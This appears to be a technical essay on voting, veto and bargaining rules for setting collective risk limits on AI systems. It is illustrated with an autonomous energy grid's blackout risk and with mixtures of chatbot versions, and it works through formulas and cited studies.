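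Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that another strategy-proof rule, which picks a person at random and follows their wishes, achieves almost none of the possible total welfare in the worst case. This happens when most people have a weak preference and a small group has a strong preference the other way. The problem did not arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. But a grid where most people save a few pounds and a few patients could die looks much more like the worst case, and the median also ignores how strongly people feel.

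Instead of a veto, the region could give exposed people extra votes. If the ventilator patient had three votes, the median would still be 1 in 10,000. With five it would be 1 in 100,000, and with seven she would decide alone. Extra votes can make no difference at first and then quickly give one person control. The median stays strategy-proof only if the region sets the number of votes in advance, based on something people can't misreport, such as medical records.

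Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider rules that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum level. This in effect gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, it prevented the worst harms but lowered average welfare somewhat. But the calculation depends on how much each person stands to lose, which people can exaggerate. A separate limit on individual risk, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year, is less vulnerable to exaggeration, because doctors and engineers can estimate a patient's risk without asking what limit she wants.

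### Developers and operators

Strategy-proofness doesn't remove conflicts of interest, because an operator who profits from a lax limit can honestly want one. Suppose the region gives the operator two seats alongside the seven residents, and both of its representatives answer 1 in 10. The median rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which allows setting B and saves an extra £30m a year. Answering 1 in 500 would have had the same effect, so the problem is that they have votes. In an online survey, the operator might not need seats if its staff could answer several times under different names.

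The simplest remedy is to use the earlier division of roles, which gives the operator no vote. If the operator must have its two seats, the region can add two fixed votes for a limit of zero. The operator could then make the limit stricter than the residents' median, but never looser.

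## Deciding which options pass by approval counts and minority vetoes

A median turns everyone's answers into one limit. A region could instead ask people to judge whole settings, and permit every setting that nobody has a good enough reason to exclude. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this task, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, part of the ASPAI project. One of their examples is an autonomous energy grid whose operators must decide which dispatch actions the system may take without human approval.

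Each person ranks or rates all the options and says which are acceptable. The rule then returns a set of permitted options, which may include every option or none. Someone else later chooses from that set. On the grid, the operator could run any permitted setting, so residents must be able to accept each one, including the one they like least.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. They also want every exclusion to be traceable to particular people or options, so that an operator can find out why setting C failed, for example.

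### Counting approvals

An approval threshold deals with the first reason. If n people take part and s(c) of them approve option c, then c passes when

s(c) ≥ α × n

where α is the required share, such as 0.5 for a majority. Dong and colleagues prove that only thresholds judge each option without regard to the others while also treating people alike, treating options alike when everyone rates them the same, and never excluding an option because it gained an approval.

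With a majority threshold, C passes if 60 of 100 residents approve it, regardless of whether the other 40 find it slightly too risky or could die in a blackout. Raising the threshold α to 0.9 would let any 11 residents block C, but they could also block any other setting, including the safest one.

Averaging people's preferences doesn't protect minorities either. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The paper estimated how much weight each person gave to features of the victims, then averaged the weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed how this averaging affects a minority when its members all share one set of weights and everyone else shares another.

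Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the two groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups agree on half of all choices, but about 12% if they agree on only one choice in six.

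Dishonesty makes this worse, because the majority can always exaggerate its weights until the average matches what it really wants. In any stable outcome, the minority therefore loses every dispute. Taking the median of each weight would let the majority win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Following one randomly chosen person would give the minority its 30%, but would leave a serious decision to chance. Real groups are less uniform than these two, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem remains when opinions vary within each group.

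### Moulin's proportional veto

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed a more direct form of protection in 1978. Everyone suggests one option, the organisers add the status quo, and people take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. The last option left is nobody's least favourite. But the result depends on who goes first, and the method works only when there is exactly one more option than there are people.

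Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, removed both restrictions by giving vetoes to groups. Roughly, 30% of the people can veto 30% of the options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the exact number for k people out of n and a list of m options:

vetoes = ⌈m × k / n⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. A group blocks an option if it has enough vetoes to strike out that option and every other option except those that all its members prefer to it. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core.

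An example from Ianovski and Kondratev fits the grid well. Suppose 60 of 100 residents rank the settings C, B, A, and the other 40 rank them B, A, C. A majority vote selects C. Under Moulin's rule, the 40 have ⌈3 × 40 / 100⌉ − 1 = 1 veto and use it against C, while the 60 also have one veto and use it against A, which leaves B. Ianovski and Kondratev think whether B or C is the better choice depends on what is being decided. A president who was only the majority's second choice would struggle to govern, but a peace settlement that 40% of people consider the worst option probably won't stop the fighting. A risk limit seems closer to the settlement, because those who lose the vote are still exposed to the risk.

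Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, and that no rule that treats people alike can give groups more veto power and still guarantee a survivor.

Often several options remain. When a region needs just one, Ianovski and Kondratev propose "veto by consumption". Everyone eats their least favourite option at the same speed and moves to their next-worst when it is gone. The last option left wins, and it always belongs to the core. In the example, the 60 finish A first, the 40 then finish C, and B wins. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's principle to choosing a fixed number of winners.

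### Adding approvals to the veto

Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so people can end up vetoing options they find acceptable. The rule can also select an option that nobody accepts. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three people and four options, a, b, c and d. Nobody approves a, and each person approves a different pair of the other three options. If each person ranks a second to last and their other unapproved option last, together they veto b, c and d, and a wins.

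They also offer a rule for ballots that contain only approvals. If every resident approves at least three of five settings, the rule guarantees that the winner never lacks support from an entire group of more than 40% of residents. Choosing the setting with the most approvals guarantees this only for groups of more than 62.5%.

Dong and colleagues keep the rankings but let people block only what they reject. Let B(S, c) be the number of options that every member of a group S prefers to option c. Under the disapproval veto core, the group blocks c if none of its members approves c and

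|S| / n > 1 − B(S, c) / m

The left side is the group's share of the people. The right side is the share of options, including c, that at least one member likes no better than c. Conflicting tastes therefore make it harder for a group to block an option. If one resident rejects setting B because it is too risky and another rejects it because it saves too little, there may be no option that both prefer to B, in which case combining their objections doesn't help them block it.

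The inequality can be restated as a budget of points. If ten residents get 10 points each and there are five settings, removing one setting takes 20 points, a fifth of the total. To improve on C, a group must remove C and every setting that any member likes no better than C, and still have points left over. Dong and colleagues prove that C fails exactly when some group of people who reject it can do this, whatever everyone else does with their points.

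### Ten people and five settings

Suppose the five settings are A, B and C, one between A and B, and one between B and C. Some of the ten residents reject C and prefer all four other settings to it, while the rest approve it. The right side of the inequality is then 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Three dissenters make up 0.3 of the residents, so they block C. Two make up exactly 0.2, so they can't block it.

The approval-weighted veto core gives dissenters more power when an option has fewer supporters. It compares the group with the people who approve c instead of with everyone:

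|S| / s(c) > 1 − B(S, c) / m

Again, no member of the group may approve c, and an option with no approvals fails automatically. In the budget version, each resident gets 100/s(c) points to use against c. If eight people approve C, the two dissenters have 12.5 points each, or 25 in total, which is more than the 20 they need.

| Dissenters | Majority vote | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
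|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C passes, 7 to 3 | C fails: 3/10 > 0.2 | C fails: 3/7 ≈ 0.43 > 0.2 |
| 2 | C passes, 8 to 2 | C passes: 2/10 = 0.2 | C fails: 2/8 = 0.25 > 0.2 |
| 1 | C passes, 9 to 1 | C passes: 1/10 < 0.2 | C passes: 1/9 ≈ 0.11 < 0.2 |

A united group of s of the n people can block any share of the options below s/n under the disapproval veto core, and below s/(n − s) under the approval-weighted one. The second formula assumes the hardest case for the group, where everyone outside it approves the option. For 5 people out of 100, the two limits are 5% and about 5.3%. For 40, they are 40% and about 67%.

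The weighted rule also requires majority approval. If more than half of the people reject an option, they outnumber its supporters, so the left side is above 1. The right side can't exceed 1, so the option fails even if the people who reject it agree on nothing else. The plain veto core doesn't require majority approval. If all ten residents ranked B first but rejected every setting, B would still pass.

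Doubling everyone's budget under the plain rule would also enforce majority approval, but it would double the power of even the smallest groups. It would also still allow new voters who reject an option to help it pass. Suppose the three dissenters are blocking C under the plain rule when five more residents arrive who reject every setting but dislike C least. The three are now only 3/15 = 0.2 of the residents, and the newcomers can't help them because they prefer no other setting to C. C then passes, although eight of the 15 residents reject it. Under the weighted rule, a new person who rejects an option can never help it pass.

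### Excluding an option because a better one exists

With one dissenter, C survives both veto rules. But if all ten residents approve B, permitting C is harder to justify. The disapproval Smith set deals with such cases by comparing options in pairs. For options c and d, let

n(c, d) = people who approve c but reject d + people who reject both but prefer c

People who approve both options don't count for either. Option c beats or ties with d if n(c, d) ≥ n(d, c). These comparisons can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the rule keeps every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties.

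Here B beats C by 1 to 0, so C fails. Whenever some options have everyone's approval, the Smith set contains exactly those options. By itself, however, it does not guarantee protection for minorities and may include options that most people reject. Dong and colleagues therefore apply it to the options in the weighted veto core.

| Rule | Share of options that a minority of s can always block | Approval required | Only unanimous options pass, if there are any |
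|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | None | Half | No |
| Disapproval veto core | s/n | None | No |
| Approval-weighted veto core | s/(n − s) | Half | No |
| Disapproval Smith set | None | None | Yes |
| Weighted core, then Smith set | s/(n − s) | Half | Yes |

The combined rule has the most guarantees, but because B suits everyone, it lets one person exclude C, and with it £20m a year, without having to show any harm. A region might want such a strict rule for a risk of mass death, but for small differences in reliability the weighted core alone seems more reasonable. And if no single setting has everyone's approval, computing the Smith set doesn't involve looking for a mixture of settings that might.

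### What happened on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 1,048 cases from five sources:

- In 319 cases, people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable.
- Sixty cases came from a survey of 301 people about who should get a donated kidney. The options were 100 imaginary patients.
- Another 60 used Moral Machine answers, with 137 countries as the voters and 100 random policies for self-driving cars as the options.
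- Nine came from surveys about political elections.
- The remaining 600 were computer simulations.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold passed an option that a minority could veto | Disapproval veto core passed an option without majority approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical questions | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
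| Simulations | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The approval-weighted veto core made neither mistake in any case, but the theorems already guarantee this. The experiments are more informative about how often the simpler rules fail. In the typical kidney case, only 8% of people approved of the least popular patient who passed the plain veto core.

Some of the simulations placed people and options along a line, and people approved every option close enough to them. This resembles the choice of a risk limit, where some people want a stricter limit and others a laxer one. In 68 of 100 of these cases, an option that a minority could veto passed the majority threshold, which was more often than in any other simulated population.

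In 175 of the 319 ethical-question cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. In 132 of these 175 cases, the weighted core also passed less popular answers. Adding the Smith set removed all of these less popular answers. In the kidney cases, adding the Smith set usually left about one patient out of 100.

None of the data concerns AI risk levels, and much of the approval data is artificial. In the kidney cases, for instance, Dong and colleagues calculated each person's score for each patient from the survey and counted any positive score as an approval, so nobody approved or rejected a patient directly. Residents choosing between blackout risks might be more united than these voters, which would give minorities more vetoes, or they might accept almost every option.

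### Small groups and the list of options

A proportional veto does little for very small groups. In a region of two million residents, 400 ventilator patients are 0.02% of the population and could block C only if the region listed about 5,000 settings. On a panel of 100 with five settings, they would need 21 seats under the plain veto core and 17 under the weighted one if everyone else approved C, so the 10 reserved seats suggested earlier would not be enough. The patients still need a separate limit on individual risk.

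Whoever writes the list of options can also change the result. The three dissenters block C under both veto rules. If the operator adds a sixth setting even riskier than C, the dissenters will rank it last. They still prefer only four settings to C, so the right side of the inequality rises from 0.2 to 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. Their share of 0.3 is now too small, and C passes. They can block the new setting, but the operator never wanted it to pass. Under the weighted rule, the operator would need to add two such settings. Adding settings doesn't change which options pass the approval threshold, because it applies to each option separately.

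One remedy is to give near-copies less weight. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) defines a version of Moulin's rule in which people and options can have different weights. If C and the decoy shared the weight of one setting, the three dissenters could block C again. But someone would have to decide which settings are near-copies, and it should not be the operator.

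Alternatively, the region could let people judge every possible limit in a range, since Dong and colleagues' definitions also cover continuous options. The result then depends on the scale instead of on which limits are listed. Suppose the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and three out of ten residents want the strictest limit. Under the plain veto core, they can block the laxest 30% of the range. That means limits laxer than about 1 in 140 if the region measures the range in probabilities, or laxer than about 1 in 1,600 if it treats every tenfold step as equal. The region should therefore fix the scale before anyone votes, as it should for evenly spaced fixed votes.

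### Dishonest answers

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, and leave open how well their rules resist manipulation. In the example with one dissenter, C passes the weighted core. But suppose one of C's nine supporters prefers B. If this resident claims to reject C and ranks it last, they become a second dissenter, and C fails. Under the median rule, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences if those preferences are single-peaked.

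Finding a useful lie may not be hard either. For Moulin's original rule, Ianovski and Kondratev describe an efficient algorithm that finds one, if one exists, for a voter who knows the other voters' rankings and judges the result by the worst option that survives.

Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by simultaneous vetoes*, designed rules that take strategic voting into account. Everyone submits a list of vetoes at the same time, and a random draw picks the winner from the remaining options. They proved that these rules avoid the coordination failures of ordinary voting, where people can get stuck with a result that a group could have improved by acting together. But a random draw suits a region that needs a single setting for the year better than a region that wants to list every setting its gatekeeper may allow.

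## Searching for a mixture of options that everyone accepts

A random draw can also satisfy people who would never agree on a single setting. Suppose the hospitals will accept a yearly blackout risk of at most 0.06%, and the operator wants to save at least £20m a year. Setting A saves only £10m, while B and C are too risky at 0.1% and 1%. But the hospitals and the operator would both accept the even draw between A and B described earlier, which has a risk of about 0.055% and saves £25m. The operator could run A on half the days and B on the other half. Any share of B between 33% and 56% would also satisfy both parties. The days should be picked at random, because an operator who chose them might run B in stormy weather, when spare capacity is expensive and blackouts are most likely.

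*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a mixture that everyone accepts, or prove that none exists, when people answer only yes or no to each proposal. Its motivating example is the review of an AI system before release, where a single objection from a safety team or regulator can block the release. These reviewers rarely describe all their preferences, but they can say whether a particular proposal is acceptable. Developers can also mix options easily, for instance by sending 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one.

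### When a person accepts a mixture

In the model, a person gives each of the m options a value between 0 and 1, written u₁ to uₘ, and has a minimum standard, or bar, τ. A mixture uses the options with probabilities x₁ to xₘ, which add up to 1. The person accepts it exactly when

x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ ≥ τ

The left side is the person's expected utility. The organisers of the search don't know the values or the bar. The bar could represent the current system, in which case "yes" means that the person considers the proposal at least as good as that system.

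With three options, every mixture is a point in a triangle. The corners are the pure options, and points nearer a corner use more of that option. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight path through the triangle, so the points where it equals the bar lie on a straight line. The person accepts the mixtures on one side of that line and rejects those on the other. With four options, the triangle becomes a pyramid with four corners and the line becomes a plane. Mathematicians call each side a half-space, even when the sides are very unequal.

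Choo and colleagues give an example with three people. The last column shows the expected utility of a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3.

| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Bar | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No pure option is acceptable to all three people. Option 2 comes closest, but person 3 values it at 0.2 and wants at least 0.3. The mixture gives everyone at least their minimum. For example, its value to person 1 is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

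Mixing options doesn't always help. In another of their examples, one person needs option 1 at least 60% of the time and a second person needs option 2 at least 60% of the time. The two shares add up to at least 120%, so no mixture can satisfy both people.

### Learning the boundaries from yes-or-no answers

To find person 3's line, the organisers first ask about each pure option, and person 3 accepts only option 3. They then ask about mixtures of options 1 and 3. Person 3 accepts mixtures with 50%, 25% and 12.5% of option 3, but rejects one with 6.25%. The turning point is therefore above 6.25% and no higher than 12.5%, and each further question halves that gap.

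All the values and bars in this example are multiples of 0.1, so the turning point must be a fraction with a denominator of 10 or less. After eight questions, 1/8 is the only such fraction left. Another eight questions find the turning point between options 2 and 3, and the two points determine the line. That makes 19 questions, including the three about pure options.

Learning all three lines would take 57 questions. Choo and colleagues' main algorithm usually needs fewer, because it learns a person's line only after that person rejects a proposal. In the example, it would work like this:

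1. The first proposal is 100% option 1. Person 1 accepts it and person 2 rejects it, so the algorithm learns person 2's line.
2. The next proposal uses as much of option 1 as person 2 will accept, which gives 37.5% option 1 and 62.5% option 2. Person 1 accepts it and person 3 rejects it, so the algorithm learns person 3's line.
3. The third proposal uses as much of option 1 as persons 2 and 3 will both accept. It contains about 29.7% of option 1, 57.8% of option 2 and 12.5% of option 3. Person 1 accepts, and the search ends.

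This takes 43 questions, and the organisers never need to learn person 1's line.

The final mixture leaves persons 2 and 3 exactly at their bars, because the algorithm favours whichever option comes first on the list. If the operator listed setting C first, the region would get as much of C as people would accept. The region can avoid this by proposing the lowest-risk mixture each time, and the algorithm would still find an acceptable mixture whenever one exists.

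### How many questions it takes

If there are 20 people and four options, and values and bars are multiples of 0.01, finding each turning point takes 15 questions instead of eight. Learning one person's boundary therefore takes 4 + 3 × 15 = 49 questions.

| What happens | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the first proposal | 20 |
| The algorithm has to learn three people's boundaries | 221 |
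| The organisers learn all 20 boundaries at the start | 980 |
| The algorithm ends up learning all 20 boundaries one by one | 1,190 |

In the worst case, the algorithm is slower than learning every boundary at the start, because it also has to keep checking new proposals.

To be always right, a method for finding an acceptable mixture must ask each person at least once, since anyone left out might reject every mixture. Choo and colleagues also construct cases where only one mixture is acceptable to everyone. By the count in their proof, the hardest of these cases need at least 33 questions for 20 people and four options. Given the gap between 33 and 1,190 questions, better algorithms may exist.

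The steps of 0.01 are necessary because, if values could be any number, no finite series of yes-or-no answers could be guaranteed to find an acceptable mixture when only one exists. If people's true values fall between the steps, the result may be up to 0.02 below someone's true bar.

Choo and colleagues also offer a randomised version for large groups. It learns the boundaries of a random sample, finds a mixture that suits the sample and asks everyone about it. Each person who says no gets twice the weight in the next draw, so the people whose demands decide the outcome soon end up in the sample. With four options the sample size is 144, so this saves nothing in a group of 20. For two million residents, the proof implies that the method would learn at most about 19,000 boundaries on average, less than 1% of the total. The proof doesn't guarantee fewer questions overall, though, because the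 method might have to put about 130 proposals to every resident, while learning a resident's boundary takes only 49 questions.

Good guesses can help a small group more. If the organisers guess a mixture that all 20 people accept, they need only 20 questions. If they start with the people most likely to object and have to learn only one boundary, they need at most 88. A guess close to someone's turning points also shortens the halving. A bad guess adds some questions but can't make the final answer wrong.

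### When no mixture works

If the inequalities have no common solution, the algorithm reports that no acceptable mixture exists. It can also identify a small group of people whose demands already conflict, without asking any more questions. By Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, this group never needs more members than there are options, so four people are enough when there are four options, even in a population of two million.

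Suppose the hospitals lowered their limit to 0.03%. The safest way to save £20m would be to run B a third of the time and A the rest, but that has a risk of 0.04%, so no mixture would satisfy both sides. Choo and colleagues conclude that in such cases the available options are inadequate, and that developers should add safeguards or safer modes of operation. On the grid, a new setting with large batteries that saved £25m at a risk of 0.02% would satisfy both sides.

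However, the proof assumes that everyone's bar is fixed. The hospitals might accept 0.04% if the operator paid for backup generators, so talks can still succeed if the offer changes. A region should also be cautious about publishing the names in the conflicting group, because the operator would then know whom to pressure.

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, ask what to do if developers have to choose from the existing menu anyway. In their example, a chatbot has two versions:

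| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient | 1% | 2% |

Suppose a safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital allows at most 9% refusals. Sending two thirds of conversations to the stricter of two model versions and the rest to the other satisfies both, with rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%. If a regulator then demands at most 0.3% harmful replies, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital's limit on refusals allows no more than 70%. No mixture of the two versions then satisfies everyone, so either the regulator or the hospital must relax its requirement.

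The organisers could choose the mixture that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, even if the organisers know everyone's values. If everyone must accept the mixture, a computer can solve all the inequalities together by linear programming, a standard technique. If the mixture doesn't have to satisfy everyone, the computer must also work out whom to leave out, and 20 people can form more than a million different groups.

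The proof uses the well-known hard problem of finding k people in a social network who all know each other. Choo and colleagues turn each member of the network into an option. They then invent stakeholders whose demands favour mixtures that split the probability equally among k members. Such a mixture gains one more acceptance for each pair of those members who know each other. A fast way to find the mixture with the most acceptances would therefore also solve the network problem.

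This difficulty matters only when there are many options. Teh and Goldberg show that a computer can solve the problem exactly in a reasonable time when there are few options. For 20 people and four options, their method checks at most 2,024 candidate mixtures.

If there are too many people to ask, Teh and Goldberg suggest learning the boundaries of a random sample of people and choosing the mixture that the fewest of them reject. The sample needed for a given percentage error doesn't grow with the population. In their simulations with 500 people and three options, a sample of 120 led to an average of fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible mixture. A developer who always consults the same teams and large customers has no such guarantee, and in the worst case everyone else rejects the result even though another option would have suited them all. Even with random sampling, the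 error rate from the simulations would mean about 30,000 extra rejections among two million residents, which could include all 400 ventilator patients.

Counting rejections also treats a narrow miss like a large one. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), by the same two researchers, instead minimises how far the mixture falls below people's bars. Yes-or-no answers can't always reveal that distance. Someone who accepts only setting A will reject both a mixture with 1% B and one with 1% C, even if C is far worse for them. The paper proves that no method using only yes-or-no questions can avoid an error that grows with the share of such people.

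### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that people judge a mixture only by its average. This is exactly right for limits on average rates, such as a chatbot's share of harmful replies, but less certain for the grid. If the region drew one setting for the whole year instead of one for each day, the average risk would stay at 0.055%, but there would be a 50% chance that the hospitals faced B's risk of 0.1% all year. The two schemes are equally good under expected utility theory, but a hospital manager may disagree. Teh and Goldberg acknowledge that their model leaves out people who care about such variation or who weight probabilities unevenly. Someone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted utility, for instance, can reject a mixture of two options that she would accept separately. The algorithm would miss this because it assumes that anyone who accepts every pure option accepts every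 mixture.

The model can represent a person who refuses any chance of getting setting C, as long as she accepts every mixture of the other settings, A and B. Her values for A and B equal her bar and her value for C is lower, so even a tiny share of C brings the total below the bar. If she also wants A at least half the time, one inequality can't express both demands. The organisers could treat her as two people and ask about each demand separately.

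They would also have to clarify what a fixed limit covers. A mixture of 99% A and 1% C has an average risk of about 1 in 5,000. The manager who refuses any risk above 1 in 1,000 would accept this mixture if her limit applies to the average, but not if it applies to each setting.

Mistaken answers are a bigger practical problem, which Choo and colleagues leave to future research. With repeated halving, the later questions are close calls, where people are least consistent. If people answer each of the last five questions about a turning point with 86% reliability, as in the hardest kidney cases, the chance of getting all five right is 47%, and the algorithm never rechecks them.

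Teh and Goldberg suggest repeating each question and using the majority answer. If the error rate is 14% and the search takes 1,190 questions, their formula requires 39 repetitions of each question for a 95% chance of no mistakes. The formula also assumes that repetitions are independent, but people who remember their last answer will probably repeat it. The method is therefore much better suited to organisations that can test each proposal, such as a customer with private test data, than to residents who answer from intuition.

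Choo and colleagues also do not consider dishonest answers, although people have a clear reason to exaggerate. In the first example, the hospitals could claim a limit of 0.04% instead of 0.06%, which would allow B at most a third of the time. The operator could claim to need £26m instead of £20m, which would require B at least 53% of the time. Either lie would work alone, but together they would lead the algorithm to produce a proof that no acceptable mixture exists, even though one does.

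Everyone has a reason to try this search, because requiring unanimity gives each person a veto. Under the veto rules that Dong and colleagues propose, a group's power to block options depends on its size, whereas here one person who rejects everything ends the search. This is reasonable for a few regulators and safety teams whose requirements are all mandatory, but among two million residents somebody will almost certainly reject every option. A deadlock leaves the old system in place. As Teh and Goldberg point out, keeping that system is itself one of the options, and some people may find it unacceptable too.

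## Bargaining between stakeholders over the risk level

In the first example of mixing settings A and B, any share of B between 33% and 56% satisfied both the hospitals and the operator. A search for an acceptable mixture can stop at any of these shares, but the operator wants the highest and the hospitals want the lowest. Bargaining theory is about how to choose among deals that everyone prefers to no deal.

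### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes such a choice using a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including by mixing options. The disagreement point is what each party gets if talks fail. Any party can make talks fail by walking out, so a deal needs everyone's consent.

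Suppose the operator and the hospitals have these invented utilities:

| Outcome | Yearly chance of a major blackout | Operator | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Setting B | 10 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Setting C | 100 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| No deal | | 0 | 0 |

Without a deal, the AI dispatcher stays off. The operator then saves nothing, and the hospitals depend on a worn-out control system that they consider as bad as setting C. (The hospitals' figures also reflect lesser faults, such as voltage dips, so they don't fall in proportion to the blackout risk.)

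A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point from the feasible set. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that such a rule can either predict what negotiators will do or recommend what an arbitrator should do. A region writing a safety specification needs a recommendation.

### Three formulas

Write x₁ and x₂ for the two parties' utilities from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities without one. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the gains:

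(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

The product is 0.18 for setting A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C, and no mixture of the three has a higher product than B. The risk level is therefore 1 in 1,000 a year.

Nash derived this formula from four axioms. The deal must be Pareto efficient. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally (symmetry). Changing the units of someone's utility must not change the deal (scale invariance). Removing options the parties did not choose must not change it either (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

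The grid example illustrates his proof. Scale invariance allows us to divide the operator's utilities by 0.7 and the hospitals' by 0.6. B then becomes (1, 1), A becomes (0.29, 1.5) and C becomes (1.43, 0), so no deal has a total above 2. In the larger, symmetric set of all deals with a total of up to 2, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). The real options are a subset that contains (1, 1), so by independence B must be the solution there too.

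Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms, without independence. In their solution, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for:

(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the highest utilities each party could get from a deal that leaves neither worse off than no deal. The solution is the best deal that satisfies the equation. On the grid, the maximum is 1.0 for the operator and 0.9 for the hospitals. Running A 4% of the time and B 96% gives each party 68% of its maximum, with a risk of 9.64 in 10,000.

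Under their replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, new options must not hurt a party if they leave unchanged the highest value the other party could get. Nash's solution breaks this rule. Suppose engineers add batteries to setting C, so that the hospitals value it at 0.5 instead of 0. Nash's solution then moves from B to C, so the safety improvement lowers the hospitals' value from 0.6 to 0.5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their value rises from 0.612 to 0.643.

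But defenders of independence can object that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can depend on an option that is not part of the deal. If the region banned that option, the original setting C, before the talks, the most the operator could hope for would fall to 0.7. The solution would then move to 32% A and 68% B, and the risk would fall from 9.64 to 7.1 in 10,000. An operator therefore has a reason to keep an extreme option available.

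The equal-gains solution, also called egalitarian, is the best deal where

x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂

On the grid, this means 12.5% A and 87.5% B. Each party gains 0.6375, and the risk is 8.875 in 10,000. Kıbrıs presents the axioms behind this solution, which include symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and strong monotonicity (new options never hurt anyone).

Critics of the equal-gains deal object that it violates scale invariance. Doubling all the operator's utilities would leave its preferences unchanged, but the deal would then have a risk of only 4.5 in 10,000. Samet and Kalai (1985) make explicit in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* that equal gains require utilities that can be compared between people. The region would first have to decide how much operator profit matters as much as a given improvement in hospital safety.

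### What happens if talks fail

Now suppose the government promises the hospitals backup generators if there is no deal. This raises the hospitals' no-deal value from 0 to 0.5 but doesn't change the settings.

| Solution | Blackout risk when no deal is worth 0 to the hospitals | When it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 in 10,000 | 5.2 in 10,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 9.64 in 10,000 | 5.7 in 10,000 |
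| Equal gains | 8.875 in 10,000 | 3.25 in 10,000 |

Under Nash's solution, A now runs about 53% of the time and B about 47%. In the original example, switching formulas changes the risk by at most 1.1 in 10,000. The promise of generators changes it by at least 3.9 in 10,000 under every formula, so a region that argues only about formulas may be overlooking a larger influence on the risk.

A better fallback can also have the same effect as extra bargaining power. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's solution, which raises each party's gain to an exponent that represents its influence. With the original no-deal value of 0, the region would have to give the hospitals three quarters of the weight to bring the risk down to about 5 in 10,000.

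Whoever chooses the default, which applies if there is no deal, can determine the result before talks begin. If the default is setting A, the hospitals already have the setting they prefer and will refuse to change it unless the operator offers something beyond the available settings. If the default is C, the operator has no reason to negotiate. If the default is an old control system in good condition, which the hospitals value at 0.75, Nash's solution is to run A 95% of the time.

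Parties may also try to worsen each other's fallback. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to situations involving threats. An operator could threaten to put the hospitals last in the queue for repairs if they refuse its offer. The region should therefore have an elected body or a regulator, rather than either party, fix the fallback by law before the talks.

### How caution weakens a bargaining position

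Suppose two parties divide a sum of money and get nothing if they fail to agree. If both are risk neutral, all three solutions split it equally. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works out the case where one party is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash's solution then gives the cautious party a third of the money, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 38%.

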